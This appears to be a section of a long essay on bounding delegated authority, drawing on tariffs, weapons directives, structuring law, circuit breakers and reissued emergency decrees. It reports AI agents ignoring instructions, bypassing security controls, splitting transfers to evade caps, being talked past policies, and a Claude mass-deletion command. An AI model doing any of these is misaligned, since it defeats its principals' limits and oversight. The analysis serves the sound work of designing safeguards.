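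Oddly, the ruling may still let a president ban a product under IEEPA but not tax it. A limit on the kind of action therefore needs a limit on the amount as well. The appeals court had objected to the amount, calling the tariffs "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration", while four of its judges would have ruled out any tariff under IEEPA. Chief Justice Roberts observed, in a part of the Supreme Court opinion that only two other justices joined, that Congress usually caps the tariffs it lets presidents impose. One statute, for example, allows at most 15 percent for 150 days.

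Limits on scope are useful because a reviewer can check them without relying on the executive's account of the facts. A month after an incident, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a workstation was compromised, but the log will show whether the agent disconnected or wiped it. The check may still come late. The lower courts paused their own rulings against the tariffs, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

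### Reversible actions

The most direct way to apply the conservative principle is to allow the agent to take only actions that somebody can undo. This limits *F* in the act-or-ask formula to the harm done until someone reverses the action, whereas the harm from an irreversible action doesn't stop.

Suppose a wrong disconnection does 9 units of harm and a wrong wipe, which destroys a ward's unsaved records, does 999. If waiting does 9 units of harm and a free and perfect reviewer is available, the agent should disconnect without asking when *p* exceeds 0.5, but wipe without asking only when *p* exceeds 0.991.

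Once the agent has taken the reversible step of disconnecting the machine, the case against irreversibly wiping it gets stronger. The intruder can no longer spread from the machine, so the harm from waiting, *D*, falls almost to zero and the threshold for wiping without approval rises almost to 1. The hospital therefore loses very little by allowing the agent to isolate a workstation but not wipe it, even when the detector is right.

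Reversibility depends on the circumstances as well as the action. A technician can reconnect a workstation in seconds, but cannot undo a missed dose of medicine if the drug chart was unavailable to a nurse in the meantime. Even the trash folder in the DelegationBench example keeps a file for only 30 days. For each permitted action, the hospital should write down who can reverse it, how long that takes and what the reversal cannot restore.

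### Caps on number and value

Reversible actions can still do great harm when a system takes many of them at once. In another incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop programs across roughly two thousand "pods", the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. The checking program detected the danger, but a simple limit on the number of pods one command could affect would have stopped the command even if the program had missed it.

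If the hospital's agent may disconnect at most 20 workstations a night, and each wrong disconnection causes 9 units of harm, wrong disconnections can cause at most 180 units of harm a night. Without a cap, a faulty detector update that flagged all 10,000 machines could cause 90,000 units.

The cap also has to suit the detector. The detector in the original example flags about 59 machines in a single sweep, so the agent would hit the cap immediately. If it disconnected 20 of the 59 at random, only about three of those would be compromised. With the detector that wrongly flags 0.01 percent of healthy machines, the agent would disconnect about 10 machines and stay under the cap.

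A cap does the most harm during a large attack. With 1,000 compromised workstations, the original detector would flag 945 machines, and the agent would have to leave 925 of them connected. Reaching the cap should therefore alert the technician, who can declare an attack and raise the cap.

The hospital could also require the agent to leave at least two working stations on every ward, because a limit on the total would still allow all 20 machines to be in intensive care. The equivalent for payments is a limit on each purchase and another on the day's total. Without the daily limit, an agent could split a large payment into small ones.

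### Actions that no trigger unlocks

Some actions should stay off limits whatever the detector reports. For the hospital, these include disconnecting any machine attached to a patient, such as a ventilator, an infusion pump or a bedside monitor. This rule is stricter than the exception for workstations that seem to be in use for a patient's care, where someone has to decide that night whether a workstation qualifies. The hospital can list the attached machines in advance and give the agent no technical means of reaching them.

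A fixed prohibition doesn't depend on the score, whereas a very high threshold protects patients only if *p* is trustworthy. A faulty update could give every ventilator a score of 0.999.

The prohibition will sometimes be wrong. If an intruder takes control of an infusion pump and raises the dose, disconnecting the pump could save the patient. A nurse at the bedside can disconnect it and can see whether the patient is in trouble, so the prohibition needs to apply only to the agent.

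Claude Code has a similar category called "hard denies". For example, its checking program is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must run the command personally or leave the automatic mode. Organizations can add their own prohibitions, which apply even when one of their users asks for the action. These added prohibitions are closer to the Covenant's protected rights because they also restrict the person giving the orders.

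The hospital should also protect whatever enforces the limits, much as the Human Rights Committee protects access to a court. The hospital's agent should never be able to alter the log, the alerts, the list of attached machines or the technician's means of reconnecting a workstation.

### What users report

Reports from users suggest that instructions alone would be an unreliable way for the hospital to impose all these limits on the agent. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts, dated January 2025 to June 2026, from eight Reddit communities devoted to AI agents, language models or programming tools.

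The researchers first read posts until they had 15 from each community that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. They sorted these into categories and used a language model to search larger samples for types they had missed. A classifier then applied the final 23 categories to all the posts. Compared with human labels on 95 posts, about 95 percent of its labels were right, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures.

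It identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Some of the categories bear directly on limits:

| What users reported | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| It departed from the expected course, such as an approved plan | 11.5% |
| It acted outside the task | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking | 4.2% |
| It bypassed a safety or security control | 1.3% |
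| It asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

Complaints that an agent failed to ask outnumbered complaints about needless questions by more than three to one. This ratio doesn't show how often agents fail, because people tend to post about what alarms or annoys them, and two of the eight communities supplied most of the posts.

Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories and reported whether the same thing had happened to them. The survey ranking was unrelated to the Reddit ranking. Five of the 17 people who rated the bypassing of security controls said they had experienced it. With so few people, the true share among similar users could be from about 13 to 53 percent.

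Participants also considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice, so a hospital that waits for complaints before tightening its agent's limits may miss them.

### Refusal as the default

If agents sometimes ignore instructions, the limits belong in separate code that the agent cannot override. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, sets out a specification for such code, which Uchibeke's company develops. The code runs before every tool call and asks a fixed series of questions:

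1. Is the agent's permission still active?
2. Does the permission include this kind of action?
3. Is there a policy for the action, and has the agent been verified to the level it demands?
4. Does the request break any rule in the policy, such as a cap of $5,000 per payment?

A wrong answer at any step leads to refusal, and so does losing contact with the checking service or getting no reply from it. The specification also provides for referring a request to a person, but the first version of the software did not do this.

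The check took a median of 53 milliseconds. Uchibeke also offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could talk an agent into breaking its rules. Under a permissive policy, they succeeded against the model 74.6 percent of the time. Under a restrictive one, a similar group failed in all 879 attempts. This is mostly because code enforces the limits, so it blocks 6,000 when the limit is 5,000, even if the agent has been persuaded to try it. The result doesn't apply to harmful actions within the limits, which the specification does not try to prevent.

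A daily cap is harder to enforce than a cap on each payment, because the code needs a running total. That total has to come from a record the agent cannot change.

### Weapons and sudden attack

The US military has set limits for systems in which either acting or waiting can kill people. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a loose standard that does not demand real-time approval of every shot. A firmer rule requires a weapon to break off or get further input from its operators if it cannot complete an attack within the period and area they intended.

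New autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive waives this review for some defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defenders can handle one by one. The exemption applies only if an operator supervises the system, the targets are equipment and not people, and the system is defending a staffed base or a vehicle or vessel with people aboard. A separate exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. The requirements for testing and human judgment still apply.

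Supervision and restricting targets to equipment are sensible limits, but they do not rule out fatal mistakes. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery misidentified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had little time to decide and fired, killing the jet's two airmen.

The directive also has an emergency clause that lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

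*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the January 2023 text within 90 days and annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid revision, especially one that shortened testing or reduced human judgment. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

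CSIS wants the update to cover the software that chooses targets and directs drones, as well as the drones themselves. Similarly, a ban on wiping the hospital's workstations achieves little if the agent can instruct the maintenance software to wipe them.

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli argues that Directive 3000.09 sets a requirement but provides no mechanism for meeting it. If a system acts by default while a human watches, any action it completes before the human can intervene is in practice unauthorized. Oktenli proposes that the system wait for a fixed period before any high-stakes action and abort if no authorization arrives. It could still move or collect sensor data on its own, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need explicit human approval.

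Oktenli also wants the check to be outside the AI model. In 2025 attackers got a model to carry out most of an intrusion against about thirty organizations by presenting the work as an authorized defensive exercise. Checking each step separately would not be enough, because steps that each look harmless can add up to serious harm.

### When waiting kills

If a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds, a system that waits for human approval and aborts when none arrives in time will let the missile through. Oktenli responds to complaints about speed by arguing that commanders won't trust a system whose actions they can't limit, so they need control before they can use its speed. That may well be true when an army decides which systems to field, but it doesn't protect a ship when nobody answers in time.

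A better reply separates doubt about the facts from doubt about authority. The ship's system can be unsure whether an object is a missile and still have clear permission to fire at anything that probably is one. When no human can answer in time, the system can only act or do nothing, so the threshold for acting is a probability of $F/(F+T)$. If a wrong action would do 9 units of damage ($F$) and the threat would do 9,000 ($T$), the threshold is about 0.1 percent. The principal can work this out beforehand and authorize action for that class of threat, which is roughly what the directive's exemption for sudden attacks does. Refusal then remains the default only for actions that nobody has authorized.

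That still leaves emergencies that nobody foresaw. A person might break the rules to save a life and accept the consequences, but an agent has no career or liberty to lose. It should raise the alarm and take any permitted, reversible steps that might help. Sometimes people will die whom a bolder agent would have saved. The argument for accepting this is that an agent free to break its limits whenever it judges that lives are at stake will also break them when it is mistaken, as GPT-4 was when it locked passengers in the elevator to protect them.

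"Inaction" also needs a definition for each system. If an agent controls a patient's oxygen supply and loses contact with the checking service, it should hold the last approved setting, because shutting off the supply is itself an action and could kill the patient.

An intruder could also exploit the default by disabling the hospital's checking service, which would stop its agent from disconnecting anything. The hospital could keep a short-lived copy of the permission on a separate machine, so that the agent could still isolate up to 20 workstations while the technician restored the service.

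## How thresholds are gamed

An intruder, an employee in a hurry, or the hospital's agent itself can exploit the rule as written without tampering with the checking service. They can split one large act into small ones that each stay under a limit, relabel a situation so that it meets the condition, or create the condition themselves. An outsider can also provoke the automatic response because the response itself does damage. A better detector helps against only some of these four kinds of gaming.

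### Splitting one large act into small ones

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires US banks to tell the government about cash transactions of more than $10,000. The government uses these reports to look for money laundering. Banks add up a customer's cash deposits over one business day, so two deposits of $6,000 on a Monday trigger a report. The count starts again on Tuesday, so a customer with $19,800 can deposit $9,900 on each day without triggering a report.

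Congress responded by making this kind of splitting, called structuring, a crime even if the money is legal. The crime depends on the customer's purpose. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), joint guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes office and four other agencies, defines structuring as carrying out cash transactions to evade the reporting requirement. The definition covers any amount, any number of days and any number of banks.

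An AI agent can get around a per-purchase spending limit by splitting its spending into smaller purchases. If a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $500 per purchase without asking, the agent can make ten purchases of $490 and spend $4,900 without breaking the limit. A $500 limit on total spending in any 24-hour period would block a second $490 purchase within that period. A daily limit that resets at midnight is weaker, because the agent can spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after.

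| Limit | Most the agent can spend in two minutes | In 24 hours | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 per purchase | No maximum | No maximum | No maximum |
| $500 per calendar day | $1,000 | $1,000 | $15,500 |
| $500 in any 24 hours | $500 | $500 | $15,000 |
| $500 in any 24 hours and $2,000 in any 30 days | $500 | $500 | $2,000 |

The company also has to decide whose spending counts toward the limit. If it runs five agents and keeps a separate total for each, together they can spend five times the limit.

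### Relabelling

Some of the best measurements of how people respond to an official line come from taxes. In Pakistan, between 2006 and 2008, crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income and not just on the part above the line. Economists call such a jump a notch. If the rate rises from $t$ to $t+\Delta t$ at an income of $Y^*$, people take home less than someone exactly on the line if their income exceeds it by less than

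$$\frac{\Delta t \cdot Y^*}{1-t-\Delta t}.$$

Suppose the tax rate on a person's whole income rises from 5 to 7.5 percent when that income exceeds 400,000 rupees. A person who earns 400,000 keeps 380,000, while a person who earns 405,000 keeps only 374,625. Nobody gains from crossing the threshold until their income passes about 410,800.

*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) examined about a million Pakistani tax returns a year. Self-employed people clustered sharply just below every notch, and fewer than expected were just above. Wage earners clustered less, partly because employers also report wages to the tax office. Kleven and Waseem estimate that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings and the rest was a change in reporting.

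There is clearer evidence of relabelling at a different threshold. Pakistan taxed people as wage earners, at much lower rates, if less than half of their income came from self-employment. Kleven and Waseem found more taxpayers than expected just below 50 percent and fewer just above, which suggests that people had moved income from one category to the other, something they could do without changing their total income.

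Vague triggers in emergency clauses make relabelling even easier. Brüning's government treated a lost budget vote as a danger to public order, and Hitler's used the Reichstag fire as a pretext for suspending civil rights. Similarly, if the company's purchasing agent may renew existing subscriptions without asking, an expensive new service can pass as a renewal. The company should use separate code to check each purchase against a list of current subscriptions that the agent can't edit, rather than rely on the agent's description.

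### Gaming without intent

An agent can game a limit without setting out to evade it. Suppose a company asks an agent to buy ten monitors at $490 each. The checking code rejects a single order for $4,900 but allows ten orders of $490 each. An agent that tries plans until one works will end up placing ten orders, whether or not it considers what the limit is for.

The agent looks for the plan *a* that is most likely to finish the task, subject to $m(a) \le L$, where *m* is the quantity the rule measures and *L* is the limit. The company cares about total spending, but *m* is only the size of the largest single purchase. The search therefore excludes any purchase above *L* and leaves the total uncapped. Training that rewards finished tasks can have the same effect. It reinforces whatever behavior finished them, including behavior that worked only because *m* left something out.

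Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two open models in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a policy that expressly prohibited splitting transfers to get around it. When the models could only write answers, they mostly followed the policy. When they could make transfers, both often broke it, and they sometimes split a payment although nobody had suggested it. The way a request described the transfer strongly affected how often they broke the policy. Requests that described an emergency produced relatively few violations, so a monitor that looked for emergency language would have missed most of them.

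Both models are old and far behind the best ones of 2026, so the violation rates are a poor guide to current agents. A stronger model may understand the purpose of a limit better, but it is also better at finding plans that satisfy only the wording. Even a model that understands a limit may break it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) places agents in 40 scenarios where breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint helps them reach a performance target. In one version of each scenario, the instructions demand the result, and in the other they only state the target. When the researchers later asked models to assess their own conduct, the models often judged it unethical.

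People often fail to exploit a threshold even when they would gain from it. In Pakistan, about 90 percent of wage earners who would have taken home more by earning less did not reduce their earnings, nor did 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to inattention and to not knowing the tax rules. They estimate that without such frictions, wage earners would have clustered ten times as heavily below the tax thresholds. An AI agent that reads the limit before every purchase and can try another plan within seconds faces much less friction. Employees' failure to exploit a badly drawn limit for years is therefore only weak evidence that a company's agents won't exploit it.

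### Bringing about the condition

If the detector flags a workstation at 9:50 p.m., the hospital's agent can call the technician, or it can wait ten minutes until its night hours begin and act without approval. South Korea's 1948 rule on emergency decrees had a similar gap, because a president could wait until there was no time left to summon the National Assembly. More accurate detection wouldn't close either gap, because the condition is met by the time the agent or the president acts.

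People can also trigger a threshold that few of them want to reach. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall to give investors time to think. Under a rule China introduced on 4 January 2016, trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 major stocks fell 5 percent from the previous day's close, and the market closed for the day if it fell 7 percent. The index fell 5 percent that first day, then reached 7 percent seven minutes after the market reopened. On 7 January the session lasted half an hour, and China suspended the rule the same day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes a similar day in New York in October 1997, when the market reopened after a 30-minute halt and fell to the next threshold within 24 minutes.

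Many traders suspect that selling speeds up as a trading halt approaches, which economists call the magnet effect. Investors who still hold shares once trading stops can't sell them, however bad the news gets, so some sell early. Their selling pushes prices closer to the threshold, which gives the remaining investors more reason to hurry.

The published version of that paper, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker. Optimistic investors in the model borrow to buy more shares, but they can't risk holding shares bought with borrowed money through a closure. They sell as the threshold approaches, so the price increasingly reflects the pessimists' views. The researchers also studied US stock index futures from 2013 to 2020. Chen told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that trading and volatility both rose as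 the market neared a halt, and that volatility rose faster the closer it came.

The magnet effect would produce that pattern, but a market that has fallen 6 percent is probably volatile with or without a circuit breaker. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short trading interruptions on two European exchanges and found no such effect. Trading slowed as prices approached the threshold, and falling prices even reversed.

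The evidence from China is also divided. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that sudden price jumps became more likely when a halt was imminent, but that volatility and the chance of a price fall did not rise. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5 and 7 percent thresholds. In contrast, *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks with their own price ceilings and found that, by one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew sixfold as the whole market neared its circuit breaker.

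Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same four trading halts, which US exchanges imposed in March 2020. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts calmed the market without harm. The WFE, the exchanges' industry association, found that traders held back just before the halts. The working group and the WFE both represent exchanges, which have an interest in defending their own rules. Chen, however, saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working as it approached the thresholds, and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts.

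Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how long the halts last. A trader has little reason to rush before a pause of a few minutes, but more before a closure that lasts the rest of the day. The 2017 version of the model fits this explanation, since its circuit breaker adds more volatility early in the day, when a closure would last longer. Under China's rule, the market closed for the day if it fell just two percentage points beyond the level that triggered the first halt. The rule may well have sped up the selling in January 2016, but it operated for only four days in a market that was already falling, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without it.

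According to the 2017 paper, regulators who choose a threshold using data from before the rule existed may badly underestimate how often it will be reached. The same is true wherever people respond to a trigger. The hospital could make this mistake with its detector. Suppose nurses start getting warnings that a workstation is about to be disconnected. A sensible nurse would quickly copy the night's drug charts to another machine, and the burst of copying would raise the detector's score.

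### Provoking the response

Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords. This protects the user from someone guessing the password, but it also lets anyone who knows the username lock the user out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. The website counts the failed attempts correctly, but its designers assumed that whoever made them was trying to get in.

An outsider could likewise disrupt the hospital by making healthy workstations look compromised so that the security agent disconnects them. This may be much easier than breaking into the workstations, because the outsider only has to imitate the signs of an intrusion, and it works better the more reliably the agent responds to those signs.

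The cap of 20 disconnections a night limits the damage, but an intruder can also exploit it. If decoys use up the cap, the agent can't disconnect the machine the intruder controls. When the agent alerts the technician that it has reached the cap, the technician should check whether the 20 machines were compromised before authorizing more disconnections, because an attacker trying to cause disruption would want the cap raised.

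### What the remedies cost

A cumulative limit is the simplest answer to splitting, but it also holds up legitimate purchases. With a rolling limit of $500, an employee who asks the agent for a $300 chair in the morning and a $250 printer in the afternoon will have to approve the printer. Employees also can't tell from the price alone whether a purchase will go through, because that depends on what else the agent has bought. If several people share the limit, one of them can use it up before the others buy anything.

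Checking a whole sequence of actions catches combinations that a total misses, such as copying a patient file and then opening a connection to an outside address. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested a monitor that compares an agent's actions so far with formally written rules, predicts violations and intervenes before they happen. It consistently reduced violations across several models and simulated tasks, including package delivery and cooking, even though the agents received the rules at every step. The study used capable models but left out those that rarely broke the rules, so the strongest agents might benefit less. Someone also has to write the rules precisely enough for software to check, and a monitor that acts on predictions will sometimes stop a sequence that would have ended harmlessly.

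A purpose test, like the one in the structuring law, covers every way of splitting a sum, but someone must prove the purpose. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the accused knew structuring was illegal. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, the ruling seriously disrupted prosecutions because investigators generally hadn't collected such evidence. Congress then removed the word "willfully" from the offence. The government must still show that the person knew about the bank's duty to report and meant to evade it.

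In practice, investigators often inferred the purpose from the pattern of deposits. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general for the US tax service, found that agents seized money mainly on the basis of such patterns and usually interviewed the owners only afterwards. The government kept $17.1 million in 231 cases where the money came from legal sources. In 54 investigations the owners gave realistic explanations, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that anyone had considered the explanations. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that the money was legal in 91 percent of the 278 sampled investigations where the auditors could determine its source.

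These figures show how easily a search for criminals can become a search for suspicious-looking numbers, though they don't show that the owners were innocent, since legal money can still be structured. The tax service largely stopped such seizures in October 2014, and FinCEN told banks in 2025 that they need not report a customer merely for transactions close to $10,000. Clustering near a threshold can also be harmless. In the Pakistani tax returns, almost 60 percent of self-employed taxpayers reported their income in even thousands, and the notches also fell on round numbers, so Kleven and Waseem had to subtract this clustering before they could measure the response to the tax.

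A company can ask whether one purchase with the same result would have needed approval, so that it doesn't have to determine what its agent intended. Ten monitors bought separately fail this test if a single order for all ten would have needed approval, while ten unrelated purchases for ten departments pass. The test is fairer than judging by the pattern of purchases, but someone still has to decide which purchases belong together, and that person will sometimes be wrong.

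Regulators can also change the threshold. The $10,000 threshold has never risen with inflation, and GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that banks file about 62 percent more reports than in 2002, though law enforcement uses only a small part of them. Banks and other institutions filed 20.5 million reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN (2025). In September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). But for several months in 2025, an order from FinCEN (2025) lowered the threshold to $200 for some businesses near the border. A customer of those businesses would then have needed at least 50 transactions, instead of one, to move $9,900 unreported. Making that many transactions is hard for a person carrying cash but would hardly hinder an agent that can place 50 orders in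 a minute.

Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder to aim just below it. This is reasonable against intruders, who have no right to know the detector's settings, but unfair to people who are expected to obey the limit. They can't comply with a number they don't know, and an agent that doesn't know its spending limit will waste time on plans that the checking code rejects. A fixed threshold is also hard to keep secret, because each response, or lack of one, helps reveal where it is. Clapham's results don't support secrecy as a cure for the magnet effect, since they showed no such effect with either disclosed or undisclosed thresholds.

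A random threshold can work even when everyone knows how it is drawn. Suppose separate code draws a new number between $0 and $1,000 for each purchase, with every amount equally likely, and requires approval if the price exceeds that number. A $490 purchase then has a 49 percent chance of needing approval. If the agent makes ten such purchases, the chance that none needs approval is $0.51^{10}$, or about 0.1 percent. Splitting the same $4,900 into 100 purchases of $49 raises that chance to only about 0.7 percent. The expected number of approval requests is 4.9 either way, because each dollar of a purchase's price adds the same amount to its chance of needing approval.

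Randomizing the threshold works only if the code records refused purchases. Otherwise the agent can retry until it draws a high threshold. The randomness also irritates employees. A $20 purchase needs approval one time in fifty, for no reason anyone can explain to the employee waiting for it, and two people who buy the same chair on the same day may be treated differently.

Removing the sudden change at the threshold is less arbitrary. When Pakistan's 2008 reform in effect replaced wage earners' notches with a schedule in which crossing a line changed only the tax on additional income, the clustering at the old notches disappeared, and little appeared at the new lines. The company could similarly increase its checks in steps as spending grows, first logging the action, then sending a message, and then requiring approval. But more steps mean more rules to maintain, and the change from acting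 without approval to asking for it can't be made gradual.

Requiring two independent signals is the best protection against provocation. Chen advises regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading and not to rely on the price level alone. The hospital's original detector caught 9 of 10 compromised machines and wrongly flagged about 50 healthy ones. Suppose the agent also needs confirmation from a separate source that recognizes 90 percent of real intrusions and wrongly confirms 2 percent of healthy machines. If the two sources' errors are independent, the agent still makes about 8 of the 9 correct disconnections but only about one of the 50 wrong ones, so the share of disconnections that are correct rises from 15 to 89 percent. An outsider who wants to disconnect a healthy machine would then have to fake both signals.

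However, if the agent needs both signals, an intruder who wants to stay connected has to suppress only one. If either signal is enough, the intruder has to suppress both, but an outsider trying to cause a disconnection has to fake only one. The hospital therefore has to decide which kind of gaming would do more harm on each machine. It might require both signals for workstations in the night pharmacy, where a provoked disconnection could delay medicine, and only one for computers in the accounts office, which nobody needs until morning.

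## Expiry dates and renewal

The longer a permission lasts, the more time people have to learn how to game it. An expiry date shortens that time and also changes what happens when neither side has a majority. Suppose that in a parliament of 100 members, 45 want to keep an emergency power, 45 want to end it and 10 abstain. The power continues if ending it takes 51 votes, much as with a decree under Article 48, but ends if keeping it takes 51 votes.

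Under a sunset clause, a power ends if parliament does nothing, so the people who want to keep it have to ask and give reasons. They usually know the most about how it has worked. At the hospital, the security team has the agent's logs, while a nurse who lost a screen one night in March is unlikely to campaign against the rule. If the permission lapses every quarter, the nurse doesn't have to, because the security team must bring the logs to whoever renews it.

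This works only if renewal is a real decision. Several governments have reduced it to a formality.

### Italian decree-laws

Article 77 of Italy's constitution lets the government issue emergency decrees, called decree-laws, in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency. The government must present a decree-law to parliament the same day, and it lapses unless parliament converts it into an ordinary law within 60 days. Rolando, Anro and Simoncini explain that a lapsed decree loses its effects retroactively, from the day the government adopted it.

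This is about as strict as an expiry date can be, and for two decades it worked. Governments issued fewer than two decree-laws a month, and parliament converted more than 90 percent of them. Later governments began to reissue decrees that parliament had not converted. On the last day of the 60, or the day after, they issued an identical text, which bought another 60 days. Simoncini (2006), in *Tendenze recenti della decretazione d'urgenza in Italia*, gives monthly averages with and without the reissues:

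| Parliament | All decree-laws per month | New decree-laws per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1953 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1976–1979 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 1983–1987 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 1992–1994 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 1994–1996 | 27 | 3.4 |
| 1996, before the court ruling | 34 | 4 |
| 1996–2001, after the ruling | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2001–2006 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

By 1996, about 30 of every 34 decree-laws were reissues of earlier ones. The government reissued one decree-law about a state holding company 22 times, and some chains of reissues lasted more than three years.

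Each reissued decree came with a new bill for parliament to consider. Hundreds of these bills slowed parliament down, so it converted fewer decrees in time and the government reissued more. Parliament hardly resisted this practice. If one chamber amended a decree before it lapsed, the government usually included the amendment in the next version, so members could change the law without waiting for the other chamber.

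The severity of the expiry probably made things worse. When a decree lapsed, everything people had done under it since the first day lost its legal basis. Few governments would let that happen over a missed deadline, especially after a long chain of decrees, when more actions would be invalidated.

In little more than a year, judges sent the Constitutional Court over 120 questions about reissued decrees. The Court had trouble answering because a decree usually lapsed before the Court could rule. *La decretazione d'urgenza tra abusi e controlli* (Chinni, 2012) describes how the Court solved this in March 1996 by transferring a question about a lapsed decree to the identical rule in the latest reissue. That October, in judgment 360, the Court struck down a reissued rule on waste recovery and held that a government may not reissue the same content unless new grounds of necessity and urgency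 have arisen.

The Court left several ways to preserve decrees or their effects, because 71 decree-laws were in force and it feared a legal vacuum. Parliament could still convert a reissued decree or pass a law preserving the effects of lapsed ones, and the ruling spared almost all the decrees already before parliament. Even so, reissuing almost stopped within months. For a short time in August and September 1999, Italy had no decree-law in force for the first time since the late 1950s.

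After 1996, a government that wanted to keep a decree had to win a parliamentary vote on it within 60 days, before it expired. Few decrees lapsed, because parliament converted nearly all of them into law.

The ruling did little to reduce the number of new decree-laws. Governments had been issuing about four a month since the 1970s and continued at nearly the same rate. Chinni reports that the rate later fell to just over two a month, but parliament was also passing fewer ordinary laws, so decrees made up a growing share of legislation. Governments also put more into each decree. "Omnibus" decrees combine unrelated subjects, and one kind, the *milleproroghe* ("a thousand extensions"), postpones many other legal deadlines at once. Members of parliament have an incentive to add their own material to a conversion bill because it moves quickly. The Italian Constitutional Court was still enforcing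 limits on such additions in 2025, according to its *Report on the Activities of the Constitutional Court for the Year 2025*, and repeated that they must concern the same subject as the decree.

### Ordinances in Bihar

An Indian state governor may issue an ordinance, a temporary law, while the state legislature is not in session. The ordinance lapses six weeks after the legislature meets again. In Bihar, the government waited for each session to end and then almost routinely reissued the ordinances that had lapsed. In 1930, President Hindenburg did something similar with Brüning's budget decree after dissolving the Reichstag.

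The economist D.C. Wadhwa came across the practice while studying land tenure and counted the cases. Bihar issued 256 ordinances between 1967 and 1981. Only 59 lasted a year or less, while 146 lasted more than two years, according to figures in the Supreme Court of India's *Dr. D.C. Wadhwa & Ors. vs. State of Bihar & Ors* (1986). The state reissued 69 of them several times with the permission of India's president, which was supposed to be a check. Eleven stayed in force for more than ten years, according to PRS Legislative Research, a research institute in New Delhi.

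Wadhwa and three people affected by the ordinances, including a student and the owner of a brick company, took Bihar to court. While the case was pending, the legislature turned two of the three disputed ordinances into ordinary acts. In December 1986 five judges struck down the third. They held that a government may not keep an ordinance in force by reissuing it without going to the legislature, and said they trusted the practice would stop. They declined to examine whether the governor had good reason to issue an ordinance.

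Instead, the practice of reissuing ordinances spread to India's central government. The judges had noted that the central government had never done this, but between 2013 and 2015 it reissued ordinances on securities and on land acquisition.

The Supreme Court returned to the question in a case about a 1989 Bihar ordinance that transferred 429 Sanskrit schools to the state. The state reissued the ordinance several times and never put any version before the legislature. Teachers who believed they had become government employees sued for their salaries. In January 2017, 27 years after the first ordinance, seven judges called reissuing "a fraud on the Constitution", according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Re-promulgation of Ordinances*.

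That ruling didn't end the practice either. PRS Legislative Research lists an ordinance on the Indian Medical Council that the central government issued in September 2018 and again in January 2019. In October 2020 the government issued an ordinance setting up an air quality commission for the Delhi region, and it reissued that ordinance in 2021 without having introduced a bill to replace it. Kerala issued 81 ordinances in 2020, and by February 2021 it had issued one of them, on a new digital university, five times.

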